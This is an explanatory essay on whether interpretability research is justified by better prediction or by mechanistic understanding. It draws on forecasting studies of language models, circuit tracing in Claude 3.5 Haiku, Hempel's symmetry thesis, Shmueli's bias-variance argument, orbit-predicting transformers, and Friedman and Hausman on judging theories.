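# Does predictive power or mechanistic insight justify research on model internals?

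## What do prediction, explanation and mechanism mean?

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the inner workings of trained neural networks understandable to people. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic procedure, so its makers can run it without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Researchers give two main reasons for studying these inner workings. Doing so may help people predict and control what the network does, and understanding how it works may be worthwhile even if predictions don't improve. Both reasons are older than neural networks, and they sometimes support different research.

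Two studies of large language models (networks that continue a text one word or word fragment at a time), both from March 2025, show how much the resulting work can differ. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) aimed to forecast which questions a model will get right. They took 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks (standard test sets) and had a language model rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning it demands. A nineteenth number recorded how hard the answer is to guess. They then put the questions to 15 language models and fitted a statistical forecaster for each, without needing to look inside any of them. Each forecaster takes the 19 numbers for a question and returns the probability that its model will answer correctly. Averaging those probabilities over a batch of questions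 estimates the share the model will answer correctly, and one minus that share is its expected error rate.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) spent much of their effort studying how a model produces single answers. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one case, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", which it could do by working out that Dallas is in Texas or by repeating a memorised phrase. The team found that internal activity representing Dallas strengthened activity representing Texas, which pushed the model towards "Austin". The model also used a shortcut alongside these two steps. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They report that their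 method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

The two teams studied different models, but a laboratory could apply both methods to the same one. Suppose it can fund only one method. The forecasts would help it decide which questions to leave to a person. The tracing would show that the model can combine two facts on the way to an answer, but would not help much in estimating the error rate on the next thousand questions. The justification for funding each method depends on what the laboratory means by prediction, explanation and understanding.

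### The basic terms

An electric kettle that switches itself off can illustrate prediction, explanation and mechanism. A household that has timed its kettle for a month can predict when it will click off tomorrow. A prediction is a claim about what a system will do in a case nobody has yet observed. The predictive power of a model or theory is how accurately it predicts cases that were not used to build it. The household's table of times is a black-box model, since it relates an input (the amount of water) to an output (the time of the click) without describing what happens in between. The forecasters that Zhou and colleagues built are also black-box models in this sense, although the team uses the term only for rival forecasters that work from the raw text of the questions.

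An explanation gives the reason something happened, such as "the kettle clicked off because the water boiled." It need not mention any internal part. Zhou and colleagues offer explanations of this kind for language models. If a question requires level 4 of some ability and the model only reaches level 2, the shortfall explains the failure.

A mechanism is the process inside a system that produces its behaviour. In a typical kettle, steam passes down a channel to a strip made of two metals, the strip bends as it heats, and the bend trips the switch. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing ones, which is now the standard definition in philosophy of science. In the kettle, the entities are the steam, strip and switch, and the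 activities are heating, bending and tripping. If nobody can name the activity that leads from one stage to the next, the account is incomplete, and they call it a sketch. On their view, describing the mechanism that produces a phenomenon explains it.

Other definitions differ in emphasis. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of interpretability methods, adopts a definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions. The definitions agree that a mechanism has parts whose activities and arrangement together produce a behaviour, and that is enough for most purposes. Mechanistic insight is knowledge of which internal parts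 produce a behaviour and how.

Understanding is the most contested of these words. For Machamer and colleagues, a description of a mechanism makes a phenomenon intelligible, and it can do so even when it is wrong. Their example is the physicist George Gamow's proposal in the 1950s that the building blocks of proteins line up by fitting into holes in the DNA molecule. The proposal was false, but it showed how proteins might get their order. Likewise, a householder who wrongly believes that a timer cuts the kettle's current can still make sense of the click.

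*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories and universities, proposes a stricter test. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The person who believes in the timer fails this test when the kettle is filled with ice, because their prediction is wrong. If understanding means being able to predict or control, an account that never helps anyone do either doesn't count as understanding, however illuminating it feels. Under the looser definition it can count, but whether the account is true is then a separate question.

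Reduction means explaining the behaviour of a whole by the properties and interactions of its parts. The kettle's strip bends because one of its metals expands more than the other, and a physicist could explain that expansion in terms of atoms. In an older philosophical model, reduction required deriving the laws of the higher level from those of the lower. Machamer and colleagues argue that this model does not fit neuroscience or molecular biology, where an explanation needs several levels at once. To understand a sodium channel, a gate in the membrane of a nerve cell, one must know its role in the nerve's signal, just as one must know that the metal strip sits against a switch to understand what its bending does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses this point to reject the charge that interpretability is reductionist. Mechanisms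 exist at many levels, and researchers can search for them without treating the lowest level as the most real.

### Three kinds of prediction

A model can predict well in one kind of case and badly in another. The household's table should do well on another litre from the same tap, but it is useless if someone fills the kettle half with ice. A person who knows that steam trips the switch can still predict that the kettle will stay on until the water boils, however long that takes. The same person can also predict that if someone props the lid open, the steam will escape into the room and the kettle will go on boiling. This last prediction concerns an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable or part, made to see what else changes.

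Zhou and colleagues measured how much less accurate forecasts of a model's success become on unfamiliar questions. Their score is the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly as a likelier success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. When the team fitted its forecasters on nine tenths of the questions and tested them on the rest, the average score over the 15 models was 0.84. The average fell to 0.81 when the team withheld whole tasks from the fitting, and to 0.75 when it withheld whole benchmarks. Researchers call the first setting in-distribution, because the test questions resemble those used to build the forecaster, and the other two out-of-distribution. Out-of-distribution cases vary in how unfamiliar they are, and a withheld benchmark of exam-style questions is still a fairly mild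 one.

Sharkey and colleagues write that accurate prediction in new scenarios is difficult, "arguably impossible", without understanding a model's internals. This is too strong as a claim about every new scenario, since the score of 0.75 shows that prediction without internals can partly succeed. The claim may still hold for situations unlike those in any test set.

The Dallas study tested predictions about interventions. If the model passes through a "Texas" step, replacing Texas with California inside it should change the answer to the capital of California, and it did. The researchers had labelled and grouped the internal activity before they measured the effects, so the result is harder to dismiss as an explanation fitted afterwards. Williams and colleagues count support for intervention among the main virtues of mechanistic explanation, because someone who knows which parts produce a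 behaviour also knows where to change it. Such a prediction is most useful to someone who wants to alter or test the network. It does not by itself show how the unaltered model will do on its next question.

### What is inside a neural network

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. A single unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes numbers x₁, …, xₙ from earlier in the network and computes

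a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is a simple fixed function. The w's and b are weights, the numbers that the network has learned (engineers often call b a bias). The result a is an activation. Other parts of the network, the attention layers, move information between positions in the text, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The procedure feeds in a passage, compares the network's guess at the next piece with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers often add further rounds of training to make the model follow instructions. Nobody writes down a method for finding state capitals at any stage. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.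 The weights and activations together make up the network's internals. Anyone who has the files can read all of these numbers exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, but the numbers are not labeled.

For the network, too, an input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. The same input can be out-of-distribution for the forecaster and in-distribution for the network. A benchmark that Zhou and colleagues withheld was new to their forecaster, but a language model's training text may have included very similar questions.

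Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing labels by looking for features. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe a feature as an interpretable property that a network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature, so researchers now mostly look for features in patterns across many neurons, which they treat as directions in the space of activations. Williams and colleagues point out that people use "feature" both for the internal pattern and for the thing in the world that it represents. In the Dallas study, the "Texas features" are internal patterns that represent Texas. A circuit is a set of features, joined by weights, that together perform a task. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a small circuit, and it fits the philosophers' definition of a mechanism fairly well, with features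 as the entities and their effects on one another as the activities.

Some tools only observe the network and others change it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations using a few active features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool with 30 million features.

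The rewriting loses some information, so an explanation based on it may not be fully faithful, meaning that it may not fully describe the process that actually produces the output. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

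Ablation switches off part of a network, often by setting its activations to zero or to an average, to show what the network does without it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more likely to refuse requests. The California swap combined the two by suppressing one set of features and activating another. Patching copies activations from one run of a network into another.

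### Two justifications

On the first justification, internals matter only as a means to better prediction or control. The test is whether a probe or a circuit beats the best method that works from the outside with similar resources. The forecasts of Zhou and colleagues are one such alternative. A correct account of the Dallas answer has no value on this view unless it helps somebody foresee errors, catch misbehaviour or alter the model. The position resembles instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe hidden reality correctly. But it does not require instrumentalism, because a person can believe that circuits are real and still decline to fund the search for them if it does not improve prediction or control.

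The second justification is that knowing how a model works is a goal in itself or a long-term investment. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka want researchers to treat models as systems to study and understand as well as tools for solving tasks. Lindsey and colleagues defend the research as an investment. They compare their method to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible, and they expect descriptive work to matter for interpretability as it did for conceptual breakthroughs in biology. People who take this view hope for practical benefits but cannot say when these will come or what form they will take, so they do not judge each project by its present effect on forecasts. If the knowledge is valued for its own sake, an explanation only has to be true, whether or not it has practical benefits.

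One person can hold both views, and the review by Sharkey and colleagues contains both. It defines understanding by practical success and warns that work on small, convenient networks may yield true statements about their structure with no immediate practical benefit. It also describes the study of artificial minds as an immense scientific opportunity and recommends pursuing scientific and engineering gains in parallel. The two justifications rarely conflict when there is enough money, but they do when a funder must choose between a project that would improve forecasts without explaining them and one that would explain a behaviour people can already forecast well.

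## Can prediction and explanation come apart?

A funder has to choose between forecasts and explanations only if people can have one without the other. In the 1940s the philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that a complete explanation always makes prediction possible. Their critics soon produced cases in which people seem to have one without the other, and more recent cases come from statistics and experiments on neural networks.

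### One form for explanation and prediction

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass tube heats first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, so its level drops. Then the mercury heats and expands much more than the glass did, so its level rises. This explanation combines facts about this case with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Anyone who accepts the facts and the laws can deduce that the mercury will drop and then rise.

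Hempel and Oppenheim generalise the example into a scheme:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (facts about the particular case)

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)

therefore E (a description of the event).

They set four conditions. E must follow logically from the statements above it, and the deduction must require at least one of the laws. The statements must be testable in principle, and they must be true.

A prediction has the same form as an explanation, but somebody derives E before it happens instead of supplying the facts and laws afterward. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served to predict the event, a claim philosophers later named the symmetry thesis.

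Hempel and Oppenheim knew that everyday explanations often fall short of this standard. They treated "the car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" as an incomplete explanation, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. They also limited their paper to laws without exceptions and left statistical laws for later. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, kept the scheme for deductive explanations and predictions but treated inductive ones separately.

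The symmetry thesis is that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Each of these claims faces different counterexamples.

### Predictions that do not explain

When a barometer falls, rain often follows. A person who treats this regularity as a law can deduce that rain is coming, but the falling barometer does not explain the rain. Low air pressure contributes to both. Defenders of the thesis can easily answer this example, because rain does not follow every fall, so the regularity is not a strict law.

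That reply does not work for the flagpole case, usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Suppose the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole casts a shadow 10 metres long. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole must be 10 metres high. This deduction uses a law, true premises and sound logic, and it gives the right answer, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The reverse deduction, from the pole's height to the shadow's length, does explain the shadow, because the pole blocks the light. An account of explanation based only on logical form cannot distinguish the two deductions, because the geometry works equally well in both directions even though the causal influence runs only from the pole to the shadow.

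In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel answered his critics by defending the claim that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, but he left open whether every adequate prediction is a potential explanation. In his example, small white spots inside the cheeks appear before the other symptoms of measles, so a doctor can predict the illness from them, but few people would say that the spots explain it. Hempel suggested that this reluctance might come from doubt about the law linking the spots to the illness, since a small local injection of the virus might produce the spots alone. The same reply works for the barometer, since pumping air out of a jar around it makes it fall without bringing rain. It does not work for the flagpole, because the law about light is not in doubt.

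### Explanations that do not predict

The philosopher Michael Scriven disputed the other claim in 1959. Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and most people with untreated syphilis never get it. A doctor who knows only that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that the patient will not develop paresis. If the patient does develop it, the doctor will cite the syphilis as the cause. Scriven concluded that an explanation can be good even when it would have supported the wrong prediction.

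Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis, because paresis so rarely follows it. He argued that, by Scriven's standard, buying a ticket would explain why somebody won a lottery. His reply is consistent with what he and Oppenheim had written about the burst tyre. The disagreement depends partly on which question the doctor is answering. Syphilis explains why this patient fell ill and an uninfected neighbour did not, but not why this patient fell ill when most other people with syphilis did not. Hempel's reply preserves the symmetry thesis, but it implies that many accepted explanations in medicine and history are incomplete.

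Scriven also drew on evolution. Suppose a flood drowns most of the animals in a valley and one species survives because it can swim. A biologist can explain the survival afterwards, but nobody could have predicted it without knowing the flood was coming. Hempel answered by distinguishing the story of evolution, which records what happened, from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The theory explains how species can change, but it does not by itself explain why a particular species died out or survived, so its failure to predict such events is not a counterexample.

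Other critics raised further objections, which the philosopher Heather Douglas recounts in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009). Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum mechanics explains single events that, according to the theory itself, nobody could have predicted. Israel Scheffler pointed out that an explanation has to be true to be acceptable, while a prediction does not. Most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. Douglas thinks they also lost interest in prediction itself, and she sees a sign of this in a change Hempel made when he reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965. He cut a paragraph saying that explanation matters because it helps people anticipate and control events.

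In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used ancient history to argue that forecasting and understanding are different achievements. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses and other celestial events from arithmetical patterns in long series of records, without any theory of what causes an eclipse. The Ionian thinkers, Greeks who lived on the coast of what is now Turkey, proposed causes but could not forecast. Anaximander, for example, held that the sun and moon are rings of fire wrapped in mist, that each shines through a hole, and that an eclipse happens when the hole closes.

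The Babylonian example is stronger than Anaximander's, because only an instrumentalist would say that the Babylonians lacked nothing. Anaximander's theory was false, so it fails Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth condition and does not count as an explanation. It shows only that people can look for causes without being able to forecast.

### When the true model predicts worse

None of these cases rules out a more modest hope, that a researcher who has found the right model will at least predict better than one who uses a wrong model. The statistician Galit Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that even this can fail. She uses a standard formula that splits the average squared error of a forecast into three parts:

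expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Noise is the variation in the outcome that no model can remove. Bias is the error that comes from a model of the wrong form. Estimation variance arises because researchers estimate the model's parameters from a limited sample, and another sample would have given slightly different values. A researcher who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, but one who wants to predict tries to reduce the total error and may accept some bias if that reduces the variance by more.

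Suppose the true relation is y = bx + noise, where the noise has standard deviation s. One forecaster knows this form and estimates b from n observations. The variance of that estimate is s² divided by the sum of the squared x values. The forecast for a new case is the estimate times x, so its variance is x² times as large. Averaged over new cases that resemble the old ones, this adds about s²/n to the squared error. A second forecaster leaves x out and always predicts zero. This forecaster has nothing to estimate but misses bx every time, which adds b² times the mean of x².

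Let s = 10, b = 1 and the mean of x² be 1. Leaving x out then adds 1 to the error, whatever the sample size. With 50 observations, estimating b adds 100/50 = 2, so the forecaster with the false model predicts better. With 200 observations, estimating b adds only 0.5, so the true model predicts better. The two are equally accurate at n = 100. The difference is small next to the noise, which contributes 100 to both totals, so at n = 50 the full errors are 102 for the true model and 101 for the false one.

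The true model predicts worse here only because its user has too little data. Someone who knew b exactly would add no error. Shmueli lists the conditions that favour the simpler model: noisy data, small samples, weak effects, and highly correlated predictors. Under those conditions, a correct but detailed account of a system, with many quantities to estimate, may forecast worse than a crude rule. Forecast accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has the right form.

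Researchers often overlook the difference between explanatory and predictive power. Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of these built or tested predictive models properly. A common mistake is to report a model's fit to the data used to build it as predictive power. Shmueli recommends treating explanatory and predictive power as separate dimensions and reporting both for every model.

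### A network that predicts orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which allowed very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravitation that also apply to falling objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation.

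They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different imaginary solar system with up to ten planets. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in a sequence. On systems not in the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they match the true values perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

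By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team reasoned that a network that had learned this law would need little further training to compute forces. They briefly trained the network on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. It then computed the forces at the remaining points poorly.

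The researchers then trained the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data, on its predictions. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include distance. As a check, the team ran the same search on predictions from a simple model that used the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law all five times.

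Missing information about mass probably doesn't explain the network's failure. A planet's path reveals very little about its mass, but the extra training included two true force values from each test system, so the network mainly had to work out how force changes with distance. It also failed after the team retrained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses. In a smaller test, the team gave three commercial language models from 2025 the true forces at 10 of 450 points in each of five systems, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were also poor.

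Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The team drew the five samples at random from the network's answers on a single set of test systems. If those answers fit no simple formula, the search could easily return a different strange formula for each sample. The experiment shows that the forces the network predicts do not follow Newton's law, but not that the network applies five laws of its own.

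Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, much as a language model treats words. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins by unrelated lists of numbers, so it has to learn which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on these lists after the network was trained, and it recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. Such imprecise coordinates would make it hard for the network to compute the distances it needs to calculate the force.

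They then trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise during training to stop small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, which are enough to work out where a planet is and how it is moving, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The networks that used more positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. As in Shmueli's example, the model further from the underlying law made the better forecasts.

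This criticism suggests that transformers can represent forces, and that the design of the 2025 network discouraged it from doing so. But in the simulations of Liu and colleagues, the strength of the sun's pull never varied, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and a network could represent the force without using it to predict. Liu and colleagues also speculate that a network that had learned Newton's law would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

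Both experiments show that a network can predict orbits very well without Newton's law. Vafa's team left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every simulated orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's rules were enough to predict it. The training did not reward the network for learning more. The Transmitter's opinion article *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that such a network could never send a rocket to the moon. That is plausible, because a rocket with its engine running does not follow an ellipse around the sun, but neither team tested it.

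### Explanations as a source of new predictions

Douglas thinks critics of the symmetry thesis went too far when they separated explanation from prediction, though she does not want to revive the thesis. In her view, Hempel and Oppenheim's mistake was to require that an explanation predict the event it explains. She asks instead that it help people make new predictions about other things, by deduction, by analogy or by working out how a mechanism would behave elsewhere. People then test those predictions and use the failures to correct the explanation. An account that leads to no testable predictions, such as Rudyard Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots, is not a scientific explanation, even if it is satisfying.

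She insists on this for two reasons. First, a feeling of understanding is unreliable, since people easily become overconfident about a story once they know how events turned out. Second, researchers who already have the evidence can adjust a theory until it fits, even without noticing, but they cannot do this with evidence they have yet to see. Magnus and Douglas (2013), in *State of the field*, accept that successful prediction is valuable only as a means to other ends, but argue that science can rarely get the same assurance in any other way.

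This proposal works well for explanations that could not have been used to predict the event they explain. A doctor who attributes paresis to syphilis cannot say which syphilis patients will develop it, but can predict that people without syphilis will not, and that curing syphilis early will prevent it. Douglas answers Scriven's argument about evolution by defining a prediction as a claim about something the researcher does not yet know, even if it lies in the past. By that definition, evolutionary theory makes many predictions, such as which fossils should turn up in rocks of a given age and how similar the genes of two species should be.

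The same answer applies to a dispute among researchers who simulate societies on computers. Joshua Epstein argued in 2008 that predictive success should play only a minor part in judging explanations, since plate tectonics explains earthquakes but doesn't let anyone predict when and where the next one will strike. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) replies that his view conflicts with centuries of scientific practice. Plate tectonics easily meets Douglas's standard because it predicts that earthquakes will cluster along plate edges.

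An explanation of a neural network can also meet Douglas's standard by producing new predictions. Tracing the steps behind the answer "Austin" did not help anyone forecast that answer, but it led to a new prediction about the California swap, which the researchers could check. Douglas does not specify how many predictions an explanation must produce, or how soon.

It is less helpful for predictions that do not explain. People can successfully forecast rain from barometer readings, but the readings don't explain the rain. Douglas answers that the causal account leads to better forecasts, because someone who starts from low pressure will find that it does not always bring rain and will look for other conditions, such as temperature and moisture.

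The flagpole example shows that testing an explanation requires predictions about interventions in particular. If the pole's height explains the shadow's length, sawing a metre off the top should shorten the shadow, and it does. If the shadow's length explained the pole's height, shortening the shadow with a lamp should shorten the pole, but the pole stays the same height.

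## Why look inside a system whose behaviour is already well predicted?

Someone who already has accurate predictions may see no reason to look for hidden causes. In the 1950s the economist Milton Friedman and the psychologist B. F. Skinner each defended a version of this view, and Hempel turned it into a formal argument so that he could examine it. Some of the best replies come from economics, where a statistical pattern that had held for years broke down when governments tried to use it.

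### Friedman: judge a theory by its predictions

A common complaint about economics was that it describes firms as choosing exactly the price and output that bring in the most profit, although surveys of business owners suggested that they do not decide this way. Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (reprinted with two replies in the philosopher Daniel Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics*, 2007) argued that the surveys were irrelevant. In his view, the goal of a science is to predict what nobody has yet observed, and the only test of a theory is how well it predicts the kind of event its users want it to predict.

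Friedman's first example is the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², where s is the distance in feet, t is the time in seconds and g is about 32. The formula is exact only in a vacuum. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and nobody can tell from that number alone whether it is close enough to zero. The formula gives nearly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but it fails badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, although the air is thinner there. The formula gives 25 seconds for the first 10,000 feet, but the real fall takes noticeably longer. Friedman concluded that people find out where the formula works by trying it, and that saying it "assumes a vacuum" adds nothing.

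Friedman also imagined a theory in which each leaf of a tree works out where it will get the most sunlight and moves there. Leaves do not do this, but the theory correctly predicts that they will usually be denser on the sunny side. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. Friedman argued that firms behave as if they maximised their returns, because those that fall too far short of doing so tend to go out of business.

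Friedman preferred the ordinary account of the leaves, in which sunlight helps them grow, to the one in which they calculate, because the ordinary account belongs to a more general theory that has survived many more tests. This preference still depends on predictions, so it is consistent with his rule. But the account that predicts more widely also describes the process correctly, and that may not be a coincidence.

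The economist Herbert Simon replied in 1963 that Friedman had misjudged what economists can observe. Friedman wanted to accept that firms end up at the most profitable prices and ignore evidence about how owners think. Simon pointed out that nobody has observed whether a firm's price is the most profitable one, because working that out is as hard for an outsider as for the owner. Evidence about the owners' calculations is easier to get, and most of it counts against the theory. Simon also gave a different reason why the falling-body formula works for the ball. A theory's conclusions will be approximately right if real conditions are close enough to its assumptions. Checking the assumptions therefore tells a user something about where to trust the theory.

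### Skinner's chain and Hempel's dilemma

Skinner, a leading behaviourist, based his case on a chain of three links. For example, an experimenter deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. The experimenter controls the first link and can observe the third, but cannot observe the thirst directly. In a 1953 passage quoted in Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), Skinner argued that if the first link determines the second and the second determines the third, then a law must connect the first to the third. If thirst = f(hours without water) and drinking = g(thirst), then drinking = g(f(hours without water)), and a psychologist can measure this combined function without knowing f or g. Skinner could therefore accept that animals feel thirst and still hold that it adds nothing to a functional analysis, which relates behaviour to conditions outside the animal.

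Hempel extended the argument to every theory that mentions things people cannot observe, such as atoms, magnetic fields or drives:

1. The terms and principles of a theory either serve their purpose or do not.
2. If they serve it, they establish definite connections among observable things. A law that states those connections directly could replace them, so they are unnecessary.
3. If they do not serve their purpose, they are certainly unnecessary.
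4. Therefore the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary.

Premise 1 is a matter of logic and premise 3 is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on premise 2. Sometimes that premise is plainly true. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, since some woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid object floats on a liquid if its specific gravity (its weight divided by its volume) is lower than the liquid's. Hempel treats specific gravity as a theoretical term for the sake of the example, but we can replace it in the law with "weight divided by volume".

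Most theoretical terms have no such definition. But in 1953 the logician William Craig proved a theorem that covers them too. If a mechanical procedure can recognise a theory's vocabulary, axioms and valid proofs, Craig showed how to construct a second theory that uses only observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences. Roughly, his method lists every observational statement that follows from the original theory, removes some of the repetitions, and makes the remaining statements axioms.

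Hempel accepted the theorem but still advised scientists to keep their theories. The substitute always has infinitely many axioms, even when a few would be enough, and Craig himself wrote that these axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". Such a list is also unlikely to suggest new hypotheses. And because the method starts from the original theory, scientists still have to find that theory first.

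Hempel's other objection concerns inferences that are probable rather than certain. He imagined a small theory which says that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. The theory also says that white phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and that anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame when the air around it is warmer than 30°C. "White phosphorus" and "ignition temperature" are the theoretical terms, and everything else is observable. None of the five signs proves that a lump is white phosphorus, so no observation in this theory follows logically from any other, and Craig's substitute would be empty. But a chemist who finds all five signs in one lump can reasonably conclude that it is white phosphorus and predict that it will catch fire in air warmer than 30°C.

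The example shows that premise 2 is false if a theory's purpose includes supporting probable predictions. A follower of Skinner could reply by adding the missing law, "anything with all five signs catches fire above 30°C". But the follower would have evidence for that law only after watching such lumps burn. The chemist can predict that the first lump will catch fire, using what is known about phosphorus from other samples.

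Hempel later doubted the view of theories behind the paper, in which separate rules connect axioms about hidden things to observations. In a lecture quoted in Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel*, he called this view "misleading in several respects", though not strictly untenable. His doubt applies to the dilemma as much as to his answer, since both rely on that view.

### The used car

In a short essay called "Why Look Under the Hood?", Hausman accepts for the sake of argument that economists aim only to predict a limited class of events. He then reconstructs Friedman's reasoning in three steps:

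1. A good hypothesis gives correct and informative predictions about the class of phenomena it is meant to explain.
2. So the only test of whether a hypothesis is good is whether it gives such predictions.
3. So any other fact about the hypothesis, including whether its assumptions are realistic, is irrelevant to judging it.

Step 3 follows from step 2, but step 2 does not follow from step 1. Hausman shows this by applying the same reasoning to used cars, where it leads to a false conclusion. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only way to judge one would be to drive it, and nothing a mechanic found under the hood would matter.

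What makes a car good is different from the evidence that it is good. A buyer cares about every trip over the next few years, but a road test covers only a few miles. If the buyer could easily test the car in every condition it would ever meet, a mechanic's inspection would add nothing. No buyer can do that, so a worn brake is evidence about trips the car has not yet made, even for someone who cares only about how it drives. In the same way, an economist who cares only about predictions can use the realism of a theory's assumptions as evidence about predictions that nobody has yet checked.

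Hausman grants step 1 although he does not believe it, and some instrumentalists would also reject it. Friedman counted only predictions about the phenomena a theory is meant to explain, whereas most instrumentalists count every observable consequence. For them, the theory of the firm also predicts what owners will say in a survey, and the survey results count against it. Friedman needs the narrower standard to dismiss the surveys, but his conclusion does not follow even on that standard.

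Hausman notes that looking inside a car matters less when the car has a long record of running well, such as a friend's old Mustang that has gone seven years without trouble. It matters more when something has broken down or the owner wants to use the car in new conditions. Theories do not wear out as brakes do, but people who do not know a theory's limits may exceed them without warning. Economic data are also harder to interpret than a road test, so other evidence is more valuable.

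The comparison assumes a skilled mechanic. Mechanics know what a worn brake does because they have seen many of them, and Hausman himself specifies a "sensible mechanic" who can judge how well the parts will serve. Someone who opens an unfamiliar machine may not be able to tell a dangerous fault from a harmless one. Hausman's argument shows that an inspection can provide relevant evidence, which Friedman's rule denies, but not that an inspection is worth more than another hour of test driving.

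Friedman came close to admitting this. He accepted that interviews with business owners can help economists understand why a prediction failed and how to revise the theory, but he thought them almost useless as tests. Hausman calls this position sensible but inconsistent. Interviews that can help explain a past failure can also help economists anticipate future ones.

### Two devices with the same record

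Suppose two sealed devices each have a dial and a display, and both display 2x for every setting x from 0 to 10. The first device doubles the setting. The second also doubles it but has a limiter that stops the display from going above 20. At x = 15, the first would show 30 and the second would show 20.

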